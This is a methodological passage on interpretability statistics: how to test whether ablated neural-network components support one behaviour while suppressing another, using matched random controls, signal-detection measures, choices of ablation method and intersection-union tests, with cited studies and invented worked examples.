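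Neuron ablations can shift a decision just as strongly. In one of the speech models, Kimi-Audio, Zhao and colleagues disabled 0.5% of the MLP neurons, chosen because they were active more often for healthy speakers. This turned 88% of the model's correct "healthy" judgements into "impaired", compared with 16% for random neurons. Zhao and colleagues say that such neurons largely shift the direction of the decision. They also warn that with only two classes, any set of neurons that moves the boundary will look specific to one class. The random control shows that the chosen neurons matter more than most, but not whether they affect the decision threshold or the model's ability to tell the classes apart.

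Sometimes the shift is only a preference for a word or letter. Zhao and colleagues asked every question with the options in both orders and averaged the results, which cancels any constant preference for one letter. Dong and colleagues reversed the question, asking whether using a tool would be a mistake instead of whether it would be wise. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, an apparent reluctance to act turned out to be mostly a preference for the word "No".

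### Testing an apparent case of opposition

Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) published ablation results that at first look like opposition. They studied a classifier that detects prompt injections, which are texts meant to make a language model ignore its instructions. To find the attention heads behind the classifier's decisions, they gave each head an "influence score", which is the head's push towards "injection" or "benign" multiplied by its share of its layer's output and by that layer's share of the total. They then ablated the six dominant heads for true positives (attacks caught) and, separately, the six for true negatives (benign prompts let through). The test set had about 30,000 prompts, roughly two-thirds of them benign.

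Their table subtracts the ablated count from the intact one, so a positive number means a loss. With the signs reversed to match the convention used so far, the results are:

| Ablated heads | Change in attacks caught | Change in benign prompts let through |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant for true positives | −257 | +50 |
| Dominant for true negatives | −138 | −9 |

Ablating the true-negative heads made the classifier worse at catching attacks, not better, so this is not mutual opposition. Those heads hardly support true negatives, since removing them reduced true negatives by only 9 out of roughly 20,000. When Bouger and colleagues chose the true-negative heads by the direction of their push alone, removing them increased true negatives by 47 and reduced true positives by 273. The signs in the table match one-way opposition, but that claim would also need a comparison with random heads and evidence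 that the loss of 9 is not noise.

A threshold shift could explain the top row. Bouger and colleagues report changes in counts rather than d′, so testing this requires an assumption about the intact classifier. Two different assumptions fit the published accuracy roughly equally well. If the classifier caught 85% of 9,000 attacks and wrongly flagged 0.5% of 21,000 benign prompts, a pure threshold shift that lost 257 hits would let through about 30 more benign prompts. If it caught 90% of 8,500 attacks and wrongly flagged 2.9% of 21,500 benign prompts, the same shift would let through about 190 more. The observed increase of 50 lies between these figures, so the row can be explained without assuming that the true-positive heads suppress a separate ability to recognise benign prompts.

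In the bottom row, hits and correct rejections both fall, which a threshold shift cannot cause. If the loss of 9 is real, the ablation slightly reduced the classifier's ability to discriminate, but if it is noise, a small threshold shift remains possible.

The formula for d′ breaks down when the hit rate or false-alarm rate is exactly 0 or 1, because $z$ is then infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and false alarms and 1 to the number of cases of each kind. With small samples, the result can depend heavily on this correction. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) studied a model that judged earthquake damage from photographs. The intact model raised no false alarms on 28 buildings that were not classed as unsafe, so its d′ of 1.52 depends heavily on the correction. Adding a pattern associated with fear raised the share of unsafe buildings the model flagged from 27.0% to 75.7%,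 but did not make it any better at telling them apart from the rest. Its c fell by 1.52 and its d′ by 0.49.

Zhou calls a change a pure criterion shift only if d′ moves by no more than 0.10. This rule is useful but may be too strict. In *Represented but misread* (2026), manipulations designed to change only the bias of a model's answers also changed d′ by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction.

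Unequal spreads are one possible cause. If the two kinds of evidence had the same spread, plotting $z(H)$ against $z(FA)$ at different thresholds would give a line with a slope of 1. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) reports slopes between 0.52 and 0.84 in three language models. With a slope of 0.6, a threshold shift that moves $z(FA)$ from −1 to −1.5 raises the calculated d′ by 0.2, although the evidence has not changed. A safer check is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack receives a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless message. AUC does not depend on the threshold, but it requires a continuous score for every case.

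### Floor and ceiling effects

A readout near its ceiling can also hide opposition. If the intact network performs Y with 99% accuracy, removing the components that suppress Y can add at most one percentage point. A missing cross effect is then not evidence against opposition, because the experiment could hardly have detected one. Mutual opposition will look like a double dissociation if both behaviours are near their ceilings, and like one-way opposition if only one is.

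A floor has the reverse effect. If the network already scores 0% on one behaviour, or 50% when guessing between two answers, an ablation cannot visibly lower that score. General damage can then look like a single dissociation, because that behaviour seems to have been spared.

Zhang and Nanda found that measuring probability can miss heads that hurt a model's performance, because a probability can't fall below zero. They altered a sentence so that the model no longer gave the original answer, then restored one head's original output at a time. The original answer's probability after the alteration was only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. Their cut-off for a harmful head was a drop of 0.027, so they missed one of the two known harmful heads, which produced a drop of 0.022. They detected both when they used the logit difference, which can be negative.

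Log-probability solves the problem at the floor but not at the ceiling. Raising a probability from 99% to 99.9999% changes the log-probability by only 0.01 nats. Yet the logit of the answer has to increase by 9.22 to get there, according to *Forbidden Facts* (2023), which recommends log-odds instead:

$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In log-odds, the readout moves from 4.6 to 13.8. Log-odds make gains near the ceiling visible, but they do not remove coupling. With only two possible answers, the log-odds of one equal its logit minus the other's.

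Accuracy changes only when the model's top answer changes, so it can miss effects even when it is well away from its limits. In two cases in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), ablation shrank the right answer's lead but left accuracy essentially unchanged. Continuous readouts can also give very different results. For one ablation in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026), the effect was 1.95 standard deviations when measured by loss and 52.5 when measured by the logit of the right answer. Both papers recommend reporting several readouts, which takes little extra compute because a single run of the model provides them all.

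### A checklist for a pair of behaviours

1. For each behaviour, write down the prompts, the right answer and the wrong answer it is compared with.
2. Check whether one readout can be calculated from the other. If it can, the cross effects are not evidence.
3. Measure each behaviour on prompts where the other's answer is very unlikely. Report prompts that put the two in conflict as a separate test.
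4. If a forced choice is unavoidable, include an unrelated third answer and check whether Y gains on it.
5. Report centred logits and probabilities together, and investigate any gain that appears in only one of them.
6. Swap the order of the options and reverse the wording of the question, in case the ablation only changed a preference for a word or letter.
7. If both behaviours come from one yes-or-no decision, report hits, false alarms, d′ and c, and the AUC if scores are available. Do not call a threshold shift opposition between two abilities.
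8. Before ablating anything, confirm that both readouts have room to rise and to fall.
9. Add a neutral task that the intact network does well but not perfectly.

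## Selecting the components and removing them

Once both behaviours have suitable readouts, the researcher selects the components for set A and set B. Mistakes at this stage can make one substrate look like two, either because the selection rule produces sets with no shared members whatever the network is like, or because the ablation code has a bug.

### Scoring the components

A sound procedure has five steps:

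1. Divide the prompts for each behaviour into discovery prompts and held-out prompts before measuring anything.
2. On the discovery prompts, ablate each component on its own and record the change in both readouts, with its sign.
3. Put the components whose removal harms X most into A, and those whose removal harms Y most into B. Make the two choices separately, so that a component can enter both sets.
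4. Write down both lists, the ablation method and the readouts.
5. Only then ablate the sets on the held-out prompts.

Held-out prompts are necessary because choosing the components with the largest measured effects also selects for measurement error. Suppose that 1,000 components have no effect on Y, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. The component whose removal seems to help most will show an average gain of about 0.32 nats, but its expected gain on fresh prompts is zero. Even when selected components do have an effect on held-out data, it can be only slightly larger than that of random components. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* chose units on 500 pairs of sentences and tested them on 500 others. Under mean ablation, removing the chosen units lowered performance by 7.88% on average, compared with 5.82% for random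 units.

Step 2 is manageable for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, but the models that Li and Subramani studied have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. At that scale, researchers estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how much the readout would respond to a tiny change in each component's output. The estimates depend heavily on the method. Li and Subramani selected heads and MLP blocks with two such methods and compared the resulting sets by Jaccard index, the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in at least one set. The index averaged 0.23 for sets chosen by different methods for the same task, but 0.56 for sets chosen by one of these methods for different tasks. A researcher who used one method for X and the other for Y could therefore find little overlap even if X and Y were the same behaviour. Both behaviours need the same scoring method,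 and the components it selects need to be checked with real ablations.

### Keeping the sign

Many studies rank components by the size of their effect and ignore its direction. The table shows how this method would rank three invented heads. The numbers are changes in the readout for X when a researcher ablates each head.

| Head | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average | Average of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
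| P | −2 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Q | +2 | +2 | +2 | 2 |
| R | −2 | +2 | 0 | 2 |

Head P supports X, head Q opposes it, and head R does one or the other depending on the prompt. If the researcher takes absolute values before averaging, all three heads get the same score. *Thinking Sparks!* scores heads by summing absolute values over all prompts. This suits its purpose of finding where importance shifts when a model learns to reason, but it discards the direction of each head's effect.

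Averaging first and then ranking by absolute size excludes R, but P and Q still tie for first and both enter the set for X. If their effects are additive, they cancel, and ablating both components leaves X unchanged. Combining them also distorts the cross effect. If P suppresses Y and Q supports it, removing both may leave Y unchanged too, in which case the researcher will miss the opposition between P and Y.

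With signed scores, only P enters set A. Q is a plausible candidate for set B because it works against X, but it belongs there only if removing it harms Y.

### Sets that are disjoint by construction

Suppose ablating one head changes X by −5 and Y by −4, and ablating another changes X by −4 and Y by −5. A rule that assigns each head to the behaviour it affects more will put the first in A and the second in B. Both heads support both behaviours, but the sets have no overlap because the rule allows each head in only one set.

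Taking the two ends of a single ranking has the same result. NeuronLLM, the method that Li and colleagues introduced in January 2026, works this way. It looks for "good" neurons, which help a language model with a task, and "bad" neurons, which hinder it. It proceeds as follows:

1. Turn each multiple-choice question into three versions with the four options in different orders, so that a lucky guess counts for less.
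2. For every MLP neuron, estimate how much its activity raises or lowers the probability of the right option compared with the other three. The estimate adds up gradients as the neuron's value goes from zero to its actual level, so it approximates the effect of zero ablation and keeps the sign.
3. Add the scores over the three versions. For each of five example questions, mark the top 5,000 neurons as good and the bottom 5,000 as bad.
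4. Discard neurons that are good for one question and bad for another.
5. Add up the remaining scores and take the top 100 and the bottom 100.

The two final sets cannot overlap, because a neuron cannot be at both ends of a ranking and step 4 has removed the neurons with mixed roles.

Li and colleagues tested the sets on four tasks: commonsense reasoning, classifying names, finding phrases and judging sentiment. They silenced neurons by setting their values to zero or excited them by doubling their values. The table gives only the silencing results, as changes relative to the intact model's accuracy, averaged over the tasks.

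| Model | Good neurons silenced | Bad neurons silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | −42.1% | +10.8% |
| Baichuan 2-7B | −46.0% | +19.3% |
| Llama 2-13B | −22.8% | +3.7% |

These are large effects for 100 neurons, about 0.03% of the MLP neurons in the smaller models, and random neurons had no comparable effect. The gains are less certain than the losses. Li and colleagues published absolute changes and wrote "Fail" where an intervention had the opposite of its intended effect. Silencing the bad neurons of Llama 2-7B failed on the phrase-finding task, and the average of 10.8% counts that failure as zero instead of as a loss. They found that intervening on good and bad neurons together worked best, but they tried mixtures from all good to all bad in steps of 10% and reported only the best one, so part of that advantage comes from the selection.

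All of this concerns two roles within one task, not two behaviours. The closest thing to a crossed test is an experiment by Li and colleagues on sentiment and commonsense reasoning in Llama 2-7B. Exciting the good neurons and silencing the bad neurons for one task improved that task but could harm the other, which suggests some conflict between them. But because the intervention combined excitation with silencing, it does not show how removing either task's good neurons would affect the other task.

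Nam and colleagues allow for a third role in causal head gating. In the basic version, they tune the gates on all the heads together, between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on), so that the model predicts the right text. A gate could end up near 1 because the head is needed or merely because nothing pushed it down. To distinguish these cases, they tune the gates twice more, once with a slight pressure towards 1 and once with a slight pressure towards 0:

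- If the gate stays high under both pressures, the head is *facilitating*.
- If the gate stays low under both, the head is *interfering*.
- If the gate follows the pressure, the head is *irrelevant*.

Like NeuronLLM, the basic method sorts components by their role in one task, but it scores each head in the context of the other heads' gates. Nam and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten random seeds and found that the roles were unstable. On grammar tasks in the smallest Llama model, 57.2% of heads were interfering in at least one run, but only 0.2% were in all ten. For facilitating heads, the figures were 72.1% and 1.2%. Facilitating heads were more stable on mathematics, where 38.3% of heads were facilitating in every run, but only 0.4% were interfering in every run. A head may therefore interfere only while certain other heads are active, and a list of opposing heads selected from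 one run is likely to differ from a list selected from another.

Researchers can also create disjoint sets by discarding the components the sets share. This is legitimate if they report the original overlap, but it does not make the remaining components specific to their task. When Li and Subramani ablated only the components exclusive to one task's set, performance on other tasks usually fell about as much as performance on the task itself. Addition was the exception, as the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

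Finally, a researcher can search for components whose removal harms X and improves Y. If the pattern holds on held-out prompts, such a set exists. But suppose X depends on ten heads, nine of which also support Y while the tenth suppresses it. The search will return the tenth head, and the researcher may conclude that the components behind X oppose Y when most of them support it. Choosing A only by its effect on X avoids this error.

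### A coding error that looks like two substrates

Huang found a different source of false separation while checking an existing program for ablating attention heads. A transformer layer places the outputs of its heads side by side in one list. A matrix called the output projection then mixes the list into the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. To remove a head, the program should have set that head's part of the list to zero before the mixing, but it applied the zeros afterwards.

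A layer with two heads shows the difference. If the heads output 3 and 1, and the projection computes their sum and difference, the layer adds (4, 2) to the stream.

| Intervention | Before the projection | After the projection |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | (4, 2) |
| Correct removal of the first head | (0, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Faulty removal of the first head | (3, 1) | (0, 2) |

The faulty version deletes part of the second head's contribution and keeps part of the first's. It is easy to write by accident because programmers intercept values with code called a hook, and the obvious place to attach a hook is the output of the attention block.

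Huang compared the two versions on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The model was given four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to produce the fourth. Across heads, the effects measured by the faulty version had a correlation of 0.057 with those measured by the correct one, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001, and the top-five lists again did not overlap.

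Both lists were for the same behaviour, model and prompts. If a researcher had used the correct program for copying and the faulty one for a second behaviour, the result would have looked like two disjoint substrates. This could easily happen when comparing lists of heads published by different laboratories. Unrelated lists also usually have no overlap, since two random sets of five heads out of 144 share no heads about 84% of the time.

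Huang's program tests for this error before each experiment by checking that the hook sets exactly the requested head's values to zero, that it leaves every other value entering the projection unchanged, and that removing the hook restores the original output. When different programs selected the components for the two behaviours, it is also worth running both programs on the same behaviour. If they select different components, their lists for different behaviours are not comparable.

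With the ablation corrected, Huang tested whether the top five heads were specific to copying by comparing copying with simple addition. GPT-2 small answered 99.5% of the copying questions correctly but none of the additions, so its accuracy on addition could not fall any further. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the right answer, which could fall on both tasks and averaged −0.83 nats for copying and −7.44 for addition.

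Huang selected five heads on 100 copying prompts and tested them on another 100. On the second set, ablating one of the five lowered the readout by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads, and none of 1,000 random draws of five heads matched the selected ones. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on both halves of the data, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

The evidence that the selected heads were specific to copying was weaker. Removing them lowered the readout for addition by about 0.27 nats and the readout for copying by 0.139 nats more. Random draws produced a difference at least this large fairly often (p = 0.078). Huang then repeated the experiment with 500 prompts per task instead of 200, having committed in advance to reporting the outcome. The difference shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274), although the effect on copying again clearly exceeded that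 of the controls. In DistilGPT2, the difference was 0.492 nats (p = 0.001).

The evidence for GPT-2 small supports an effect on copying, but not one specific to copying. The experiment also doesn't show the effect of removing all five heads together, because Huang averaged the effects of removing them one at a time. Addition is a weak comparison because GPT-2 small cannot add, so a fall in the log-probability of the correct sum may reflect general disruption more than damage to any arithmetic ability.

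### When different kinds of ablation disagree

Researchers must also choose whether to replace a component's output with zero, its mean or a value from another input (resample ablation). The choice often makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the five heads most important for a set of school mathematics problems lowered a Llama model's performance by 40.6% under zero ablation and 36.3% under mean ablation. In *Successor Heads* (2023), ablating a head that helps with sequences such as Monday, Tuesday had a total effect on that behaviour of 27% under mean ablation and 30% under resample ablation. *Beyond Importance* (2026) compares deleting a component's output with swapping in the output from another prompt. The difference between these two interventions had the same sign whether deletion used zero or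 mean ablation, but its size depended on the kind of deletion.

But the sign of an effect can also change depending on whether a head is set to zero or to its mean. One experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, measured the activity of a feature, a pattern in the residual stream that responds when a word or phrase appears for the second time. Setting one head in layer 12 to zero reduced this activity by 57%, so the head seemed to drive the feature. Setting the same head to its mean *raised* the activity by 7%. Another head's effect was −19% with zero and +4% with the mean. This was a single experiment on one layer, and it measured an internal signal instead of a behaviour, so it does not show how common such reversals are.

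A reversal can arise if, for example, a head adds 1 to the logit of Y's right answer on the tested prompt, adds 3 on average over other texts, and subtracts 2 on one of those texts.

| Replacement | New contribution | Change in Y's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −1 |
| Mean | 3 | +2 |
| Value from the other text | −2 | −3 |

Zero ablation suggests that the head supports Y, and mean ablation that it opposes Y. Both measurements are correct, because the head helps compared with adding nothing but less than it usually does. In general, if the head contributes $a$ on the tested prompt and $\mu$ on average, zero ablation changes the logit by $-a$ and mean ablation by $\mu - a$. The signs differ whenever $a$ lies between 0 and $\mu$. In a real network, later layers also respond to the replacement, which can cause further disagreement.

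The choice of texts used to calculate the mean matters as much as the kind of ablation. Suppose a head in set A subtracts 2 from the logit of Y's answer on every Y prompt and is inactive elsewhere. If the researcher averages its output over the Y prompts, the mean contribution is −2, and mean ablation changes nothing. If the average comes from texts where the head is inactive, the same ablation raises the logit by 2. A mean taken over the test prompts can therefore completely hide steady suppression, which a test for opposition should detect.

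Mean ablation can also fail to separate sets that zero ablation separates. In a pilot test for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean-ablating either five "reasoning heads" or five heads important to the original model lowered a model's score on competition mathematics from about 60 to about 50. The researchers chose zero ablation for the main experiments. They argued that no suitable reference texts existed for such varied problems, and they wanted to know what happens when the heads are completely off. Their reasons are defensible, but choosing a method after seeing which one separates the sets makes a finding of separation more likely. It is better to choose the main method before the held-out test and report results from the other methods alongside it.

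The least harmful constant, which Li and Janson used to measure the damage from replacement values, is the basis of a fourth method that they call optimal ablation:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[L\big(M_a(x),\, M(x)\big)\right]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction for input $x$, $M_a(x)$ is its prediction when the component always outputs $a$, and $L$ measures the distance between the two. Li and Janson start with $a$ at the mean and adjust it by gradient descent. The best constant gives an average loss no higher than zero, mean or resample ablation does. Resampling is included because its loss is an average over many constants, none of which gives a lower average loss than the best one.

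In their test with sentences about Mary and John, Li and Janson also compared each method with a more careful one, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. Optimal ablation ranked the components most like this method did, with a rank correlation of 0.907. The correlation was about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

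Optimal ablation needs some changes before it can test for opposition. The loss $L$ is at its minimum of zero for the intact model, so an ablation that improves Y counts as damage because it changes the prediction. The researcher therefore has to use $L$ only to find the constant, and then measure X and Y with their usual readouts. Choosing the constant that gives the best performance on Y could create a gain that has nothing to do with the removed component, because if many prompts share an answer, the constant could push the model towards that answer. The best constants for X prompts and Y prompts may also differ, and using both would mean that the own effect and the cross effect came from two different interventions. Fitting one constant to the discovery prompts of both behaviours avoids this, though that constant will be slightly less than optimal for each.

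When the ablation methods disagree, the researcher should publish a full effect table for each, along with the texts used to obtain the mean and resampled values. A cross effect that is positive under every method is good evidence that the component's output was suppressing Y. If it is positive only under zero ablation, Y may have improved because zero is an unusual value for the component or because the ablation removed a constant contribution. If it is positive only under mean or resample ablation, the replacement may be adding support for Y that the component did not provide on those prompts. In either case, the claim should name the kind of ablation.

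## Running the crossed ablations and testing the four effects

Once the sets, readouts and ablation method are chosen, a researcher can fill in the effect table. This takes many more runs than the table has cells, because each effect needs a comparison with random ablations and an error estimate.

### The runs

All of the following runs use held-out prompts:

1. Run the intact model on the prompts for X, the prompts for Y and a neutral task.
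2. Run it again with the ablation code switched on but no components selected.
3. Ablate A and measure all three readouts.
4. Restore A, ablate B and measure them again.
5. Ablate A and B together. (The result helps later, in working out why a behaviour improved.)
6. Ablate many random sets matched to A, many matched to B and many matched to the two combined.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 with smaller and larger versions of A and B.

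The researcher should save the readout for every prompt in every run, because the tests compare runs prompt by prompt.

Step 2 is a null test, which Kaplan (2026) recommends in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Before measuring whether further training has changed a model's behaviour, Kaplan compares two samples of answers from the same model, which should show no difference. When answers vary by chance, the test measures how large an effect noise alone can produce. Log-probabilities do not vary by chance, so any difference in step 2 beyond rounding error points to a bug. Log-probabilities also give more precise estimates. In a simple case in Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, scoring the probability of the right answer instead of one sampled answer removes two-thirds of the variance of the average score.

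The neutral task detects general improvement as well as general damage. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* reports that ablating a group of heads in OLMoE, a model that sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, made the model better at predicting text. The gain was larger on texts outside the category used to find the group. A gain in Y that also appears on unrelated tasks is poor evidence that A opposes Y in particular.

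Several neutral tasks are better than one. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, scores a head by the damage its removal does to the target task minus the largest damage it does to any other task. For five heads that one model used to add and subtract clock times, the damage was 1.875 nats on the target and at most 0.486 on the others. The score is a demanding test of specificity, but it would miss opposition, because a task that improves never shows the largest damage. To detect opposition, the researcher has to report each task separately.

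Step 7 matters because components can stand in for one another. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) used GPT-2's weights to find a group of 30 closely connected heads. Five were induction heads, which help a model copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Wang ablated parts of the group and measured how much better the model predicted a random string the second time it appeared. Wang compared each part with five random sets of the same number of heads from the same layers.

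| Ablated heads | Copying ability lost | Median random set | Most harmful random set | Rise in loss on ordinary text (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 induction heads | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 0.09 |
| 1 head in layer 4 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.03 |
| The other 24 heads | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% | 0.21 |
| Those 24 and the layer-4 head | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 0.31 |
| All 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% | 0.51 |

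Adding a single head to the ablated set raised the loss from 13.5% to 72.9%, although ablating that head alone caused a loss of only 1.9%. A cross effect could appear just as suddenly, so a null result at one size is weak evidence about other sizes. Removing a very large set can do so much damage that a change in Y would be hard to interpret. In GPT-2-large, removing the corresponding group of 184 heads raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats. It is best to choose one size for the main test in advance and use the others to check whether the signs hold.

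### Matched random controls

The researcher draws each random set from components outside both A and B, because a control for A that included parts of B could damage Y for that reason alone. The researcher then ablates the random set by the same method as the tested set.

Huang could build 1,000 control sets without extra runs by averaging the effects of heads already ablated one at a time. Averaging does not give the effect of ablating a whole set, because the effects of its members do not simply add up, so the researcher has to ablate each random set. With 200 sets for A, 200 for B and 300 prompts for each of three tasks, that means running 360,000 prompts, which is easy for a small model but takes a lot of compute for a large one.

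It is tempting to save money by drawing fewer sets. If $k$ of $N$ random sets have an effect at least as large as the tested set's, the Monte Carlo p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{N+1}$$

With five random sets, $p$ cannot fall below 1/6, or 0.17. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 sets, and reaching 0.001 takes at least 999. Some researchers instead divide the difference from the average control by the standard deviation of the controls. When *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery* did this with five controls, one effect was 36 standard deviations from the average, which the paper attributes to an unusually small spread among the controls. Even if the effects of random sets follow a normal distribution, the true spread could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate from five draws.

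Comparing with only the median random set can also be misleading. In Wang's table, removing the 24 heads did more than twice as much harm as removing the median random set, but removing one of the five random sets did nearly three times as much harm as removing the 24 heads. This row is therefore no evidence that the 24 heads are special.

Removing sets of neurons matched for size and layer can still do different amounts of general damage. Wang also removed the 1,000 neurons most strongly connected to the induction heads. In GPT-2, this reduced copying ability by 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons, and raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.11 nats, compared with 0.05. In the similarly sized Pythia-160m, it reduced copying ability by 37.1%, compared with 5.1%, but raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.42 nats, compared with 0.09. Much of the lost copying ability in Pythia could therefore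 reflect general damage, which makes the random neurons a weak control there.

To match for general damage, the researcher can draw extra random sets, test them on the neutral task and keep those that do about as much harm there as the tested set. If none does enough harm, larger random sets may, though they will no longer match the tested set in number of components. Matching matters most when a cross effect is close to zero. For example, ablating A might leave Y unchanged, while random sets that do equal harm to the neutral task lower Y by 0.10 nats. A may then be suppressing Y, with general damage cancelling the gain from ablating it. This result does not establish opposition, but it is not clean evidence of independence either.

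Sometimes too few components remain for a matched control. In Pythia-2.8B, Wang's group contained 443 of the 1,024 heads, including more than half of the heads in 17 layers. Removing it destroyed 97.1% of the copying ability. Random sets with the same number of heads in each layer had to reuse 222 members of the group, and they destroyed 90.5%. Random sets from outside the group, matched only in number, destroyed 2.9%. Neither comparison is satisfactory, since one control removes half of the group and the other comes from different layers. Wang reports both, which is the least a researcher should do. There are also three ways to get a better control:

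- Test a smaller set, made up of the highest-ranking members.
- Match within bands of neighbouring layers instead of single layers.
- Use smaller components, such as neurons, so that each layer has more to draw from.

It also helps to count the possible controls. If a set has five heads in one layer and 11 others remain there, the researcher can test all 462 possible controls. If only six others remain, there are just six possible controls, so $p$ can't fall below 1/7.

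If removing almost any components destroys the behaviour, no control can make the experiment informative. In GPT-Neo-125M, removing random sets of 32 heads from outside Wang's group destroyed 63.5% of the copying ability, and Wang does not count that model as evidence.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher measures both behaviours in nats on 400 prompts each, and every effect has a standard error of 0.03.

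| | Change in X | Change in Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate A | −0.40 | +0.12 |
| Ablate B | +0.03 | −0.35 |

Suppose too that the neutral task barely changes, and that all the effects except +0.03 clearly exceed those of matched random sets.

Researchers often summarise such a table with an interaction contrast, which measures how far the effect of an ablation depends on the pairing of set and behaviour:

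$$C = [\Delta_X(A) - \Delta_Y(A)] - [\Delta_X(B) - \Delta_Y(B)]$$

Here $C = (-0.40 - 0.12) - (0.03 + 0.35) = -0.90$. If the errors of the four effects are independent, the standard error of $C$ is $\sqrt{4 \times 0.03^2} = 0.06$. The contrast is 15 standard errors from zero, which is decisive evidence that the sets do different jobs. But it is no evidence of opposition, because very different tables can give the same contrast:

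| Pattern | A on X | A on Y | B on X | B on Y | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invented example | −0.40 | +0.12 | +0.03 | −0.35 | −0.90 |
| Double dissociation | −0.45 | 0 | 0 | −0.45 | −0.90 |
| Shared substrate | −0.60 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −0.90 |

Writing each effect as the ablated readout minus the intact one shows why:

$$C = R_X(\text{A ablated}) - R_X(\text{B ablated}) + R_Y(\text{B ablated}) - R_Y(\text{A ablated})$$

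The intact model cancels out of the contrast, which compares the two ablations only with each other. The contrast therefore cannot show whether either ablation improved anything.

The researcher therefore has to test each effect separately. Both own effects are more than 11 standard errors below zero. The gain in Y is four standard errors above zero, with a one-sided p-value of 0.00003. The gain in X is only one standard error above zero (p = 0.16), so it could easily be noise. This is one-way opposition, in which A supports X and works against Y, while B supports Y and has no reliable effect on X.

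### Testing for mutual opposition

The null hypothesis for mutual opposition is that at least one of the four signs in the effect table is wrong. An intersection-union test rejects it only if every effect passes its own one-sided test at the chosen level, such as 5%. *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets* (Berger and Hsu, 1996) applied this kind of test to generic drugs, which must be neither much stronger nor much weaker than the original.

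An intersection-union test needs no correction for multiple testing, although running several tests usually calls for a stricter level because each one is another chance of a false positive. Suppose that three of the signs are right but B has no effect on X. The researcher will wrongly conclude that the opposition is mutual only if the test of B's effect on X passes by chance, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other three tests to pass as well can only make the error rarer. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) makes the same point, that the researcher has only one opportunity to reject the combined hypothesis by mistake. If two effects are truly zero and their tests are independent, the error rate is at most 0.25%, according to a calculation in *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021).

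The p-value for the whole claim is the largest of the four, which is 0.16 in the example. The comparisons with matched random sets are part of the same claim, so the full test has eight parts and still needs no correction for multiple comparisons.

A claim of one-way opposition needs a stricter significance level if the researcher did not say in advance which cross effect would be positive, because there are then two chances to find a positive effect. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) explains that this correction is needed when claiming that at least one of several effects exists. For two tests, halving the level from 5% to 2.5% is enough, and the gain in Y in the example passes easily.

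An intersection-union test often misses real effects. If each of four independent tests has an 80% chance of detecting its effect, all four will succeed only 41% of the time. To guarantee an 80% chance overall, each test needs a 95% chance. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates* mentions the option of relaxing the significance level for each test to compensate, but that would be unwise here. Own effects are usually so large that their tests nearly always pass, so if one cross effect is truly zero and the other is large, the real false-positive rate will be close to the relaxed level.

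### Testing for mere separation

The p-value of 0.16 does not show that B has no effect on X. No statistical test can show that an effect is exactly zero, but a test can show that it is too small to matter. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends using two one-sided tests for this. The researcher chooses a margin, $m$, and tests two hypotheses: that the true effect is a gain of at least $m$, and that it is a loss of at least $m$. Rejecting both leaves only effects smaller than $m$ in either direction.

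For the example's effect of +0.03, the result depends on the margin:

| Margin | p for a gain of at least $m$ | p for a loss of at least $m$ | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.004 | Undecided |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | below 0.001 | Any effect of B on X is negligible |

A 90% confidence interval gives the same answer. It runs from about −0.02 to +0.08, which extends beyond a margin of 0.05 but lies inside a margin of 0.10. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each end corresponds to a one-sided test at 5%. Berger and Hsu warn that this agreement between the interval and the test does not hold for equivalence tests in general.

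To call A and B merely separate, the researcher must show that both own effects are negative and both cross effects lie within the margin. This is another intersection-union test, and the example fails it at either margin because ablating A raises Y by 0.12. For one-way opposition, it is enough to rule out a meaningful gain in the other behaviour, since a loss would also fit the pattern. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes this simpler test, which has only an upper limit.

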